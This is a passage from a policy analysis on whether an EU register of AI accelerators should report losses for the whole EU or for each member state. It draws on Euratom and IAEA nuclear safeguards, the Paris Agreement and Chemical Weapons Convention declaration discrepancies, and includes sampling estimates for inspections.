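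Conditions on customers would be harder to handle, because computing time, unlike chips, can be mixed. A cloud company might spread each customer's work across all 1,000 accelerators in the hall, including the 600 with American conditions. If those conditions excluded Chinese customers, running a Chinese customer's work this way would break them, even though only 60% of the work ran on the restricted accelerators. The company would have to reserve some of the other 400 accelerators for that customer or turn the customer away. The company could tell from its logs which accelerators had done the work, but an inspector would have to ask for them.

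American rules on chips also change often. If the register stored the full conditions for every accelerator, each change could mean rewriting hundreds of thousands of entries. A short code that refers to a published list would be easier to update, but the conditions on an accelerator could then change after a company had bought it. The Commission objected to this kind of risk in the nuclear negotiations, when it refused to let a new act of Congress change the terms of cooperation. A chip agreement could protect buyers by holding each chip to the conditions in force on the date it was imported.

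Such an agreement could copy other parts of the nuclear one, including the promise not to impede free movement and the lists of approved destinations. The EU could tell the United States each year how many accelerators were subject to American conditions, without revealing which companies had them. If chips were diverted, the United States would deal with one body instead of 27 governments.

Washington might not want this. By 1995 the EU no longer depended on American nuclear supplies, and the Commission estimated that American companies could lose potential business worth up to about 10 billion ecus (the forerunner of the euro) if there was no agreement for many years. But the EU depends almost entirely on American chip designs, and the United States can already demand information from Nvidia and its customers directly. Europe's main leverage is ASML, whose machines chipmakers need, but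 Hoos warned that using it could badly damage or even destroy the company.

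## What nuclear inspectors conclude about the EU and about each state

Euratom keeps one set of nuclear accounts for the whole EU. The IAEA checks those accounts from outside and publishes conclusions about individual states, but it draws none about the EU as a whole.

The arrangement dates from an agreement that Euratom, the IAEA and seven member states without nuclear weapons signed in Brussels on 5 April 1973. The IAEA published it as *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973), and specialists call it INFCIRC/193, its document number. Countries without nuclear weapons join the agreement when they join the EU, so it now covers every member state except France, which has its own agreement.

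### Promises by states, accounts by Euratom

In Article 1, the states promise to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, while Euratom promises only to cooperate. The difference follows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which binds states and which Euratom has never joined.

Euratom, however, keeps the accounts. The preamble mentions records that allow accounting "for the Community as a whole", and Euratom, not the governments, sends the IAEA the monthly reports. The IAEA verifies the findings of Euratom's system, partly by taking its own measurements. Twice a year it sends Euratom a statement of how much each material balance area should contain, so both can check whether their records agree.

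The agreement sometimes treats the states as one unit and sometimes separately.

| Question | Answer in the agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Who promises to accept safeguards? | The states |
| Who sends the accounts to the IAEA? | Euratom |
| Who receives the IAEA's conclusions? | Euratom, for all interested parties |
| Who gets the exemption for small amounts? | All the states together |
| Who appoints arbitrators in a dispute? | Euratom and the states jointly choose two of the five |
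| Whom can the IAEA's board tell to act? | Euratom or the state concerned |

Under this rule, the 26 states together can have no more than one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium exempt at any time, unless the IAEA's board allows more. Uranium with lower enrichment counts for less toward the limit. If a Belgian laboratory's exempt material takes up most of the kilogram, little remains for a laboratory in Poland.

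The last row of the table matters most when something goes wrong. Under Article 18, the board can call on Euratom or a single state to take urgent action. Under Article 19, if the IAEA can't verify that nobody has diverted material, the board can report this to the UN Security Council. It must first give Euratom or the state concerned a reasonable chance to reassure the board. The board can therefore deal with one state without accusing the other 25.

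The agreement also requires a more technical conclusion about each material balance area, stating the amount of material unaccounted for and the margin of error. Each area is at a known site in a known country, so the IAEA can add up the figures for one state or all of them.

### From Sweden to Finland, France or Japan

Under the agreement, a shipment between two of its 26 states is a "domestic shipment", as if both plants were in the same country. Only a transfer out of the whole group counts as leaving "the States".

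France complicates this because it belongs to Euratom but isn't one of the 26. A shipment from Sweden to France leaves "the States" but stays within the Community, so only some of the export rules apply. The agreement would treat the 40 fuel assemblies from the earlier example this way.

| Destination | Does the shipment leave "the States"? | Must Euratom notify the IAEA in advance? | Can the IAEA make a special trip to check the fuel before it leaves? |
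| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finland | No | No | No |
| France | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The final column concerns "ad hoc" inspections, which the agreement allows for transfers into and out of the 26 states but not for transfers within the Community. The IAEA can still learn of the shipment to Finland from the monthly reports and check the fuel during routine inspections at either plant.

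The agreement also sets out who is responsible for imports and exports in transit. Responsibility passes from the exporting side to the importing side at a point they agree on, and no later than when the material arrives. A country does not become responsible for material just because it passes through. A chip register could use the same rule for its national totals. A server driven through Germany from Rotterdam to Poznań would then never count towards Germany's total, but the Netherlands and Poland would still have to agree on when it moved from the Dutch total to the Polish one.

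### Who declares what under the 1998 protocol

The 1973 agreement has a serious gap. It is designed to check the material that operators declare, so a government that wanted a bomb could build a secret plant and not declare it. Iraq had a secret weapons programme while under safeguards, one of the cases that led the IAEA to seek more powers.

EU countries accepted these powers in a supplement, the EU's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999). The parties signed it in September 1998, and it entered into force on 30 April 2004, after all the member states had ratified it. It gives the IAEA more information and lets its inspectors visit any building on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples of soil, water or air elsewhere in the country to look for traces of nuclear work.

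The protocol divides the new declarations between Euratom and the states.

| Who declares | Main subjects |
| --- | --- |
| Each state | Nuclear research that uses no nuclear material; factories making sensitive equipment, such as parts for centrifuges; exports of such equipment; nuclear plans for the next ten years |
| Euratom | Uranium mines; uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for fuel; material exempt from safeguards |
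| Both | Buildings on nuclear sites; certain radioactive waste |

Euratom mostly declares materials to the IAEA, while states mostly declare activities and equipment. The Euratom Treaty gives the Commission power over uranium, but not over a workshop that makes metal tubes and has never held uranium. Only the state's government can tell the IAEA about that workshop or let inspectors in.

The protocol also requires Euratom to report some transfers that the 1973 agreement treats as domestic, namely shipments of impure uranium and thorium from one member state to another. These reports contain much the same data as those for imports and exports. For exports, the threshold is 10 tonnes of uranium a year to one country, and the report for each calendar year is due by 15 May of the next. A shipment in January 2026 might therefore not appear in these reports until May 2027.

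Governments must report transfers of specified equipment between member states. The list includes complete reactors, machines for enriching uranium and equipment for making heavy water. The sending state reports each item's identity, the quantity, the date and the place where the receiving state will use it. The receiving state confirms the information only if the IAEA asks. Governments must report exports within 60 days after the end of the quarter. If that deadline also applies within the EU, the IAEA might not hear about a machine that moved on 2 January until 30 May.

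An AI chip is more like this equipment than like uranium. The nuclear precedent for tracking such equipment across internal borders is therefore quarterly government reports, which are much slower and less centralised than Euratom's accounts. However, a state can ask the Commission to carry out some of its duties under the protocol, and some states may have done so for equipment.

### What the IAEA concludes each year

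The best result a state can get is the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful use. To draw it, the IAEA must find no sign that anyone has diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. The state must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material, and an additional protocol. Without the protocol, the IAEA can conclude only that the declared material remained in peaceful use.

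According to the IAEA's summary, it applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) has set out the results in a table, which in simplified form looks like this:

| Type of agreement | Number of states | Conclusion for 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
| | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful use; the IAEA is still looking into undeclared activities |
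| | 1 | None, because the state has an outdated protocol for small quantities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| | 14 | None, for the same reason |
| Agreement covering particular items | 3 | Those items remained in peaceful use |
| Voluntary agreement (nuclear-weapon states) | 5 | Material under safeguards at ten selected facilities remained in peaceful use, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

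The numbers add up to 190 states, with no separate entry for Euratom or the EU. France is in the last row, so its conclusion covers only material at selected facilities. The other 26 EU members have comprehensive agreements and additional protocols. Even if all 26 got the broader conclusion, the IAEA couldn't extend it to the EU as a whole, because it doesn't check all of France's nuclear material.

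The number of broader conclusions didn't change in 2025. In a statement to the IAEA's board in June, the EU (2026) noted that 75 states had received one and that the IAEA was still evaluating another 63. Ukraine again did not receive a broader conclusion, because conditions beyond its control kept inspectors from verifying some of the material it had declared. The IAEA did draw a narrower conclusion for Ukraine and found nothing to suggest a weapons programme.

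A broader conclusion means that the IAEA has looked for signs of a secret nuclear plant in a country, with fairly wide access, and found none. It doesn't prove that no such plant exists. The IAEA also has to renew the conclusion each year, as Ukraine's case shows.

### Why the IAEA evaluates states

The IAEA draws conclusions about whole states because, legally, states made the promise it is checking. It is also more practical, because a weapons programme would probably involve several sites that only a government could coordinate. An inspector who looks at one plant at a time might see a research project in one city, a factory making precision tubes in another and an unusual uranium purchase, each with an innocent explanation, but together they would be more suspicious.

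EU totals alone could hide that combination. Some member states have large nuclear industries, so a few extra centrifuge parts would hardly stand out in EU figures, though they would in figures for a country with no enrichment plant. But an evaluation of one state must also cover what it can get from its neighbours. This is presumably why the protocol requires data on transfers between member states, even though the 1973 agreement treats many of these transfers as domestic.

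The IAEA's own argument in Europe has been largely about efficiency. In the IAEA's *Agreement Reached on Integrated Safeguards in European Union* (2010), Olli Heinonen, then the agency's head of safeguards, said that once it was confident that a state's nuclear activities were purely peaceful, it could use less prescriptive, more customised measures, which would reduce the burden on the state and the work for inspectors. The IAEA and the Commission had just agreed on how to do this in all EU states without nuclear weapons that had significant nuclear activities. The agency calls this "integrated safeguards", and 71 of the 75 states with a broader conclusion in 2024 had it.

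The agency does need to be selective. It carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states in 2025, an average of fewer than 16 per state, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). A country with dozens of nuclear plants needs far more verifications than a country with a single hospital laboratory.

The "state-level concept" extends this approach. The IAEA draws up a plan for each state, based on the state's circumstances and on objectives that are the same for all states with comprehensive agreements. The plan determines which inspections the IAEA carries out and how it evaluates the results. The IAEA can use only the powers that the state's agreements already give it. Two reactors of the same design in different countries might get different numbers of visits because the IAEA knows more about one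 country than the other.

### Can this approach fit Euratom?

Mildenstein, the Commission legal officer, sees a tension between the state-level concept and Euratom's supranational powers, because the concept in principle involves only the IAEA and one government. If the IAEA evaluates Germany as a state and then changes its inspections there, it isn't obvious how much say the Commission should have.

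Because so much of the protocol concerns undeclared activities, Mildenstein describes Euratom's role under it as that of a "mere information broker" between the states and the IAEA. The protocol also added government representatives to the committee in which Euratom and the IAEA discuss their cooperation. The Euratom Treaty gives the Commission's inspectors access to all relevant places, data and people, which could be read as letting the Commission look for undeclared material too. Mildenstein finds strong arguments for this reading but considers the opposite one equally plausible.

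Mildenstein nevertheless concludes that the two approaches are compatible, because they differ in scope. Euratom checks whether operators have used their nuclear material as they declared. The state-level concept covers a country's nuclear activities as a whole, which is beyond Euratom's powers. The IAEA also still needs Euratom's cooperation to apply the 1973 agreement, under which the two organisations share inspection work at the plants but draw their own conclusions.

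The wording of the 1973 agreement supports this view, since it combines promises by states with accounts kept by Euratom, and conclusions about states don't contradict it. Mildenstein is less certain about how the concept will work in practice. The IAEA's plans for individual states are internal documents, but it negotiates the inspection rules for each plant with Euratom. Mildenstein expects that some working arrangements will have to change, and wants the Commission to make sure that treating member states differently doesn't become discrimination.

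The Commission could object by asking for consultations under the 1973 agreement if it thought the IAEA was concentrating too heavily on particular facilities. But the EU doesn't seem to regard the concept as a threat. In its June 2026 statement, it supported the concept as a way to make safeguards more efficient and effective, and asked for more information as the IAEA develops it.

One recent case shows how the two systems can help each other. IAEA inspectors using their powers under the protocol found undeclared nuclear material at a site in a member state. The operator had earlier reported it as used up, thrown away or turned into waste, so it was no longer in the accounts. Mildenstein links the case to the Commission's June 2021 warning to the Portuguese research centre discussed earlier. The IAEA did not take enforcement measures itself but gave the information to the Commission, which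 could sanction the operator directly.

Mildenstein doesn't consider this a diversion, and the material was apparently just badly stored and recorded. But Euratom's accounts alone hadn't revealed it, because an operator that has written off material no longer has to explain where it is. A chip register would have the same weakness with accelerators that a holder reported as scrap.

### What Britain had to rebuild

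The United Kingdom left Euratom on 31 January 2020, and Euratom's rules stopped applying there at the end of that year. The UK kept its nuclear plants and their records but had to replace most of the system around them.

| Before | After |
| --- | --- |
| Operators reported to the Commission under Euratom law | Operators report to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear regulator, under British law |
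| Commission inspectors checked the plants | The regulator has its own safeguards inspectors |
| Britain, Euratom and the IAEA had a three-party agreement | Britain has its own agreement and additional protocol with the IAEA |
| Euratom's agreements with supplier countries covered Britain | Britain has its own agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia, among others |
| Britain was inside the Euratom area | Britain and Euratom have a nuclear cooperation agreement |

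The British government began this work long before Brexit. Parliament passed the Nuclear Safeguards Act in 2018, and Britain signed its new agreements with the IAEA in June of that year. If the agreements with supplier countries hadn't been ready, some nuclear trade could have stopped, even though the material in Britain was as safe as before.

Dividing the accounts was simpler in principle, because every material balance area was either in Britain or outside it. The regulator could take over the balances for the British areas. If Euratom had kept only a Community-wide total, someone would first have had to count the nuclear material in Britain.

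Transfers between Britain and the EU have become harder to follow because the Commission no longer receives reports from both the sender and the recipient. If a Dutch plant sends uranium to a British one, the Dutch plant reports to the Commission and the British plant reports to the British regulator.

Britain's departure was legally easier in one respect, because it is a nuclear-weapon state and its agreement with the IAEA is voluntary. If a country such as Finland left, the Non-Proliferation Treaty would require it to have a comprehensive agreement, and the 1973 one covers only members of the Community. Finland had its own agreement before it joined the EU, and it might be able to revive it, because Article 23 suspends such older agreements only while the common one applies. It would still need a national authority that could take over the accounts on the day the Commission stopped keeping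 them.

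## Whether findings on chips should cover the EU or each state

After inspectors compare a chip register with the hardware, someone has to announce a finding for either the whole EU or each member state. An EU-wide finding would mean that officials can account for all the registered accelerators in the EU, taken together. A state finding would mean the same for a single member state. The IAEA publishes conclusions about states, mainly because states made the promise that it checks. No government has made a comparable promise about chips, so the EU could choose either kind of finding.

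### The case for an EU-wide finding

The argument for an EU-wide finding starts with the free movement of goods. Accelerators can move to another member state overnight, so a national total is soon out of date. One body would hold the accounts for all 27 member states, which share an external border. Supplier countries mostly want to know whether chips have crossed that border undetected, and a single finding would be enough for that.

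Accelerators can move freely between member states. Because a Polish company can also rent accelerators in Germany, the number of accelerators in Poland is a poor guide to the computing power that Polish companies use. But a register that recorded every transfer could still produce a total for each state at midnight on any date, with uncertainty only about accelerators in transit. Free movement is therefore a good reason for the register to cover the whole EU, but a much weaker reason for the findings to cover the EU rather than each state.

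One body does hold the accounts for uranium, but chip accounts would not have to be kept that way. In the mixed design described earlier, national databases would hold the companies' names and addresses, and national authorities would probably do most of the inspecting. Even if the Commission held all the records, it could produce a separate list for each of the 27 member states as easily as a single EU list. The IAEA already draws conclusions about individual states from Euratom's single set of accounts.

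The common border is the strongest part of the argument for an EU-wide finding. If someone drives a server from Rotterdam to Poznań without reporting it, EU law still applies to it and inspectors can still visit it, which they couldn't do if it went to Minsk. Losing a chip from the EU is more serious than having the wrong address for one inside it, so it makes sense to have a finding on such losses. However, 27 national customs services guard the border, and an EU-wide finding wouldn't show which of them needed help.

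A single EU finding would also have a political advantage, because it would give suppliers less basis for dividing member states into groups, as the American rule of January 2025 did. But if the finding were negative, a company in Finland could lose access to chips because of a badly run warehouse in Greece.

### The case for state findings

The argument on the other side is that states make the promises, control national security and can leave the EU.

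A register under EU law would mostly impose duties on companies. If governments ever agreed on a treaty to limit computing power for AI, the parties could be the member states, the EU or both, as in the Paris climate agreement. A state that had made its own promise under the treaty would need its own finding, but no such promise exists at present.

National security is a better reason, because the register would presumably exempt military accelerators, leaving a gap in each state's accounts that only its government could explain. Article 14 of the 1973 agreement between Euratom, the IAEA and the states similarly lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that its commitments allow. Submarine reactors are the usual example. The state must inform the IAEA and Euratom and make clear that it won't use the material in weapons. The IAEA learns the amount of material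 but doesn't approve the activity or receive classified details. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

A chip register could copy this. If the Dutch army took 500 accelerators from a civilian data centre, the Dutch government would notify the register, which would move them to a line labelled "military use". The EU-wide finding would then cover every chip except those on that line. Without the requirement to notify, a company could explain away missing accelerators by claiming that the army had them and that the details were secret.

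The possibility of a state leaving is mostly a reason to keep separate accounts for each state, as Britain's departure from Euratom showed. The site accounts would already provide this, because every site is in one country. But if Finland left with 30,000 accelerators, a recent finding on Finland would still help, because the other members would know that inspectors had tested the figure within the past year and wouldn't have to rely on what Finnish companies had reported.

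The best reason for making a finding on each state is probably that national authorities control nearly all the means of detecting undeclared accelerators. A register's balance covers only declared ones. To find a warehouse of smuggled accelerators, officials need search warrants, tax records and data from the electricity grid. If nobody assessed how well each state had searched, an EU-wide finding would rest on the assumption that all 27 had searched properly.

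### 200 missing in the Netherlands, 200 extra in Poland

Suppose inspectors count every accelerator in the EU on the same day and get these results. The numbers are invented.

| | In the register | Counted | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | 20,000 | 19,800 | −200 |
| Poland | 5,000 | 5,200 | +200 |
| Other 25 member states | 175,000 | 175,000 | 0 |
| EU | 200,000 | 200,000 | 0 |

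The EU total balances because the Netherlands is missing 200 accelerators and Poland has 200 extra. These may be the same accelerators, in which case a company probably moved 25 servers and forgot to report it. If they are different accelerators, the matching numbers are a coincidence, and 200 registered chips have disappeared while 200 unregistered ones have turned up.

Serial numbers settle the matter. The register's software needs two lists for the whole EU:

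- missing = serial numbers in the register that inspectors found nowhere
- unregistered = serial numbers that inspectors found but the register doesn't contain

If a company moved the Dutch servers to Poland, both lists are empty. If the chips in Poland are different ones, each list has 200 entries. The EU totals are equal in both cases, because the difference between them is the length of the first list minus the length of the second.

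Uranium powder has no serial numbers to list, so a gain in one country could hide a theft in another. This is a good reason for Euratom to calculate the material unaccounted for separately in each material balance area. For chips, the example is an argument against relying on totals and against state findings drawn in isolation, but not against an EU-wide finding that uses serial numbers. If a lorry driver had delivered the servers without paperwork, a Dutch inspector with only the Dutch list would wrongly report a loss of 200 accelerators, and a Polish inspector would wrongly suspect smuggling.

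The counts have to take place on the same day in every member state, for the same reason as at a company with several sites.

### 0.02% or 4%

If 200 accelerators disappear from an EU stock of one million, the loss is 0.02%. If they all came from a member state with 5,000, that state has lost 4%.

The buyer of the stolen chips gets the same 25 servers in either case, so the percentage doesn't measure the harm. It is more useful for judging how well holders look after their chips. A loss of 0.02% could be bad luck at a few companies among thousands, but a state that loses 4% probably has a warehouse with poor security or a company that sells to smugglers.

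If the rules allow a percentage of chips to be missing, an EU-wide finding can be positive despite a large loss in one state. With a tolerance of 0.1%, 1,000 accelerators out of a million could disappear. All of them could come from the state with 5,000, which would then have lost a fifth of its chips while the EU still passed.

A tolerance of zero wouldn't work either, because out of a million accelerators, someone will always have thrown a few away without a record. Every finding would be negative, and people would stop paying attention. Publishing the number, as in "Officials can't account for 37 accelerators", would be more informative than a simple yes or no, and people could compare it with next year's figure.

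### What the sampling would cost

Inspectors can't count every accelerator each year, so the findings would mostly rest on samples. Whether an EU-wide finding would be much cheaper than 27 separate ones depends on what the inspectors are trying to detect.

Suppose each of the 27 states has 10,000 accelerators, 270,000 in total, and inspectors want a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The sampling formula introduced earlier gives these results.

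| Goal | Checks for an EU-wide finding | Checks for 27 state findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect 100 missing accelerators | about 8,000 | about 7,900 |
| Detect a loss of 1% of the stock | about 300 | about 7,900 |

The reason is that the number of checks depends mainly on the share of chips missing. For a 95% chance of detection, and as long as the sample is a small part of the stock:

checks ≈ 3 ÷ share missing

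Detecting 100 missing accelerators takes almost the same number of checks whether findings cover each state or the EU as a whole. If each of the 27 states has 10,000 accelerators, 100 missing from one state is 1% of its total, and inspectors need about 300 checks there, or about 8,100 across all the states. A finding for the whole EU also needs about 8,100 checks, because 100 is a 27 times smaller share of the EU's 270,000 accelerators.

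With a goal of 1%, an EU-wide finding needs only 300 checks, or about 11 per state, because it is much less demanding than separate findings for each state. One percent of the EU's stock is 2,700 accelerators. If a Polish company had sold 100 accelerators to smugglers and nobody else had lost any, the 300 checks would have only about a 10% chance of including one of them.

The larger sample can also support both state and EU-wide findings. If inspectors check 294 accelerators in each state, they have about a 95% chance of detecting 100 missing ones, whether these all come from one state or from across the EU. An EU-wide finding with the same fixed goal therefore needs no checks beyond those already made for the 27 state findings.

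However, each state finding would have a 5% chance of missing a loss of 100 accelerators. If every state had lost 100, the chance of detecting all 27 losses would be 0.95²⁷, or about 25%, so at least one state would probably receive a positive finding wrongly. Repeating the checks every year would reduce this risk, because a loss in the same state is unlikely to be missed year after year.

Real member states also differ greatly in size, and a percentage goal would treat the small ones harshly.

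| Accelerators in the state | Checks to detect 100 missing | Checks to detect 1% missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 14 | 225 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 294 |
| 100,000 | 2,950 | 298 |

With the percentage goal, inspectors would examine almost half the chips in the smallest state and 0.3% of those in the largest. A fixed number matches the harm better. The IAEA also sets fixed amounts, such as 8 kg of plutonium, based roughly on what a country would need for a first bomb. But a fixed goal of 100 would let a state with 90 accelerators lose all of them. A sensible compromise might be a goal of 100 accelerators or 10% of the state's stock, whichever is smaller. The state with 500 would then need 28 checks.

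### Joint climate targets

The EU and its member states already have a joint target under one treaty, the Paris Agreement. They aim to cut net greenhouse gas emissions by between 66.25% and 72.5% from 1990 levels by 2035. According to *Paris Climate Agreement and EU Climate Targets*, a study by the think tank cep, international law requires them to make their best efforts to meet this target, but not to guarantee it.

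The *Paris Agreement* (2015) lets countries act jointly if they tell the treaty's secretariat what emission level each of them has taken on. When they act through an organisation like the EU, each member state is responsible for its own level together with the organisation. Each state compiles a national inventory of its emissions, and the EU combines these into one of its own. The older Kyoto Protocol was more lenient towards individual states, because all members of a group counted as having met their targets if the group met its combined target. The national figures mattered only if the group failed.

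This works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. If Sweden cuts more than planned, the extra cut makes up for a shortfall in Germany. A treaty limit on computing power could work the same way. If the EU could have at most two million H100-equivalents, it would hardly matter to other countries whether they were in Spain or Austria.

Missing chips are different, because a surplus in one state doesn't make up for a loss in another. If thieves take 200 accelerators from the Netherlands, 200 extra in Poland don't make anyone safer. The climate precedent therefore supports a joint limit on how many chips the EU has, but not offsetting one state's missing chips against another's surplus.

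The emissions inventories count road fuel emissions in the country where the fuel was sold. If a French driver fills up in Luxembourg and drives home, the emissions count as Luxembourg's. Luxembourg's figure is therefore higher than its own drivers' emissions, but nothing is counted twice and the EU total is right. A chip register could also use an arbitrary rule to decide which state counts a server in transit, such as one on a German motorway, as long as all 27 states used the same rule.

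### Chemicals that don't add up

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, takes the opposite approach. All 27 EU members belong to it, but the EU itself doesn't. Each state makes its own declarations every year, under a rule quoted in *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty's inspections. If a Dutch company sells a listed chemical to a Polish one, and the year's trade in that chemical between the two countries exceeds a threshold, the Netherlands should declare an export and Poland an import.

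The two states' figures often disagree. According to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), the OPCW records a discrepancy if one state declares trade above the threshold and the other declares none, or if their figures differ by more than the threshold. The threshold is 30 tonnes a year for the most widely traded chemicals, so smaller differences don't count. Still, of 807 transfers above the thresholds in 2023, the OPCW (2025) found discrepancies in 567, or about 70%, involving 89 states.

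This has been going on for years. Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *MATCH 2.0*, put the rate at between 66% and 75% in every year from 2017 to 2023. (Their figure for 2023 is 75%, although the OPCW's own counts come to 70%.)

Most discrepancies have mundane causes. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) notes that a comma marks the decimals in some countries and the thousands in others, so a figure such as "1,500 tonnes" can be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January can cause a discrepancy in both years. Some companies name a country that the goods only passed through. States also set different thresholds for what companies must report. In 2008 the treaty's members adopted guidelines on declaring imports and exports, which the WTO describes as an attempt to harmonise reporting and reduce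 discrepancies. Judging by the discrepancy rates since 2017, the guidelines didn't solve the problem.

One cause particularly relevant to the EU is that the convention treats shipments within a customs union as international, but customs rules don't. Vestergaard and colleagues report that some smaller or less experienced companies may therefore fail to declare these shipments to their national authorities. *MATCH* (Marshall, McAllister and Vestergaard, 2023) illustrates this with invented countries. A company in Gondwana sends phosphorus trichloride, which has many industrial uses but can also be used to make nerve agents, to Baltica. The buyer sends some of it on to Laurentia and Nena, which are in a customs union with Baltica.

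| Shipment | Does the sender declare it? | Does the receiver declare it? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gondwana to Baltica, 78,646 kg | Yes | Yes | The declarations match |
| Baltica to Nena, 32,600 kg | No | Yes | The treaty body sees a discrepancy |
| Baltica to Laurentia, 35,500 kg | No | No | The treaty body sees nothing |

The shipment to Laurentia is the most worrying, because it doesn't even raise the discrepancy rate.

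It is unclear how often this happens inside the real EU. Neither the OPCW's account of the discrepancies nor either of the two MATCH reports gives a separate figure for trade between member states. The OPCW held one of its two 2024 workshops on discrepancies in Madrid, and national officials named customs unions as a cause. This is some evidence of a European problem, but it doesn't show whether the rate within the EU is above or below 70%.

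The rate also doesn't mean that criminals divert 70% of shipments. Marshall and colleagues worry that a real diversion could go unnoticed among so many innocent mistakes. The system is slow. States declare a year's trade in the first quarter of the next year, and the OPCW tells them about discrepancies in the summer. If a company lost a shipment in January 2025, the two governments might not learn that their figures differed until the summer of 2026. Resolving the discrepancy can take several months to more than a year, according to Vestergaard and colleagues, and some authorities never get a reply from the other country.

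For the most dangerous chemicals, both states must notify the OPCW before each transfer, and this rule works far better. The OPCW counted 29 such transfers in 2023, and both sides had notified and declared 28 of them. These shipments are few and closely watched, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But it suggests that the trouble comes from each country adding up a year's trade separately, not from having national declarations.

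The MATCH project, which the Stimson Center runs with Canadian funding, tested a shared electronic ledger in which the companies at both ends of a shipment record it. The software flags differences between their entries before anyone adds up the national figures. The tests have so far used only fictional countries and companies, so they show that the software works but not that real companies would use it properly.

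A chip register should therefore calculate its state totals from shared transfer records rather than ask 27 governments for their own. Serial numbers would remove mistakes about units and mixtures, and a common EU law would remove the differences in thresholds. That would leave the problem of companies not knowing they have to report moves within the single market, which the register would have to address through publicity, inspections and daily location checks.

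### A finding for each question

The best design would probably combine an EU-wide finding on whether chips have been lost with findings for each state on where the chips are.

The register's operator would publish the EU-wide finding once a year. It would be the number of registered accelerators that are in no site account and have no recorded export or destruction, excluding those in transit that are not yet overdue. The count should include chips that holders have written off as lost, because otherwise a company could improve the EU's result by giving up the search. Inspectors' samples would show how reliable the accounts are.

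Each state finding would cover whether the accelerators registered in that state are at the sites listed in the register, and whether there are signs of undeclared sites. Timed replies can't reliably show whether a chip is in Luxembourg or Belgium, so inspectors would need to visit more sites in small countries and border regions. To look for undeclared sites, they could compare the register with sales records, seizures and unusual electricity use. The finding should list which of these checks they made, because "no sign of undeclared sites" is very weak evidence if nobody looked for them.

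National authorities would probably carry out many of the inspections, but they shouldn't write the findings about their own countries. Officials from the register's operator or from other member states could write those findings.

The eight accelerators that disappeared on the way from Rotterdam to Poland show why the EU needs findings both for each state and for the EU as a whole. Neither country's accounts included them, so inspectors could visit every site in both countries and find no discrepancies. Only the EU-wide finding, which includes accelerators in transit, would show the loss.

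| EU-wide finding on loss | State findings | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing missing | Wrong locations in two states | A company moved chips without reporting it |
| Nothing missing | Signs of an undeclared site in one state | Someone smuggled chips in or never declared them |
| Chips missing | All positive | Chips disappeared in transit |
| Chips missing | Wrong locations in one state | Chips disappeared from a site in that state |

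### Who receives the findings, and what happens next

The EU-wide finding should be public. It contains no company names, and supplier countries and the European Parliament would both want to see it.

State findings need more care because, in a member state with a single large data centre, a finding about the state is in effect a finding about one company. A rule in the 1973 nuclear agreement could help. It lets the IAEA publish even summarised information on nuclear material only if the states directly concerned or Euratom agree. A chip law could send the full state finding to the government concerned and the Commission, let the other member states read it in confidence, and publish only a short conclusion.

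If the EU-wide finding showed a loss, the operator would put the missing chips' serial numbers on a list that customs computers check, and the last holders would have to explain what happened. The Commission would inform any supplier country whose conditions applied to the missing chips. The EU should try to get suppliers to promise to consult before restricting exports, as the United States promised in the nuclear agreement. A supplier could then stop selling to the company that lost the chips without punishing the other 26 countries.

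If a finding on a state was negative because chips were in the wrong place, the companies would correct their accounts and count their stock more often for a while. The EU couldn't respond by restricting chip sales to that state, because this would undermine the free movement that the register is meant to preserve. If the state's government had neglected its duty to inspect, the Commission could take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines, though such cases often take years.

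The state's own police and prosecutors would at first handle any signs of an undeclared site. They could get a search warrant and use the register to help identify any chips they found. Until they had finished, the operator should mention the case alongside the EU-wide finding, since every chip in the register can be accounted for even if a site holds many chips that were never registered.

Besides positive and negative findings, inspectors need a third option for when they can't reach a conclusion. A data centre may refuse entry while it challenges the inspection in court, or a new register may have too many errors to be useful. Without a third option, officials would be under pressure to give such a state the benefit of the doubt. The IAEA's treatment of Ukraine is a better model, since the agency limited its conclusion to what its inspectors could support and did not accuse the country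 of anything.

Governments may still worry that state findings would help the United States rank member states again, as it did in January 2025. The EU could ask supplier countries to base any general restrictions on the EU-wide finding alone, but it couldn't force them to. But the United States made its 2025 ranking without any such findings, so keeping them secret would offer little protection. A country with several years of positive findings would at least have evidence to show if it were put in the lower group.
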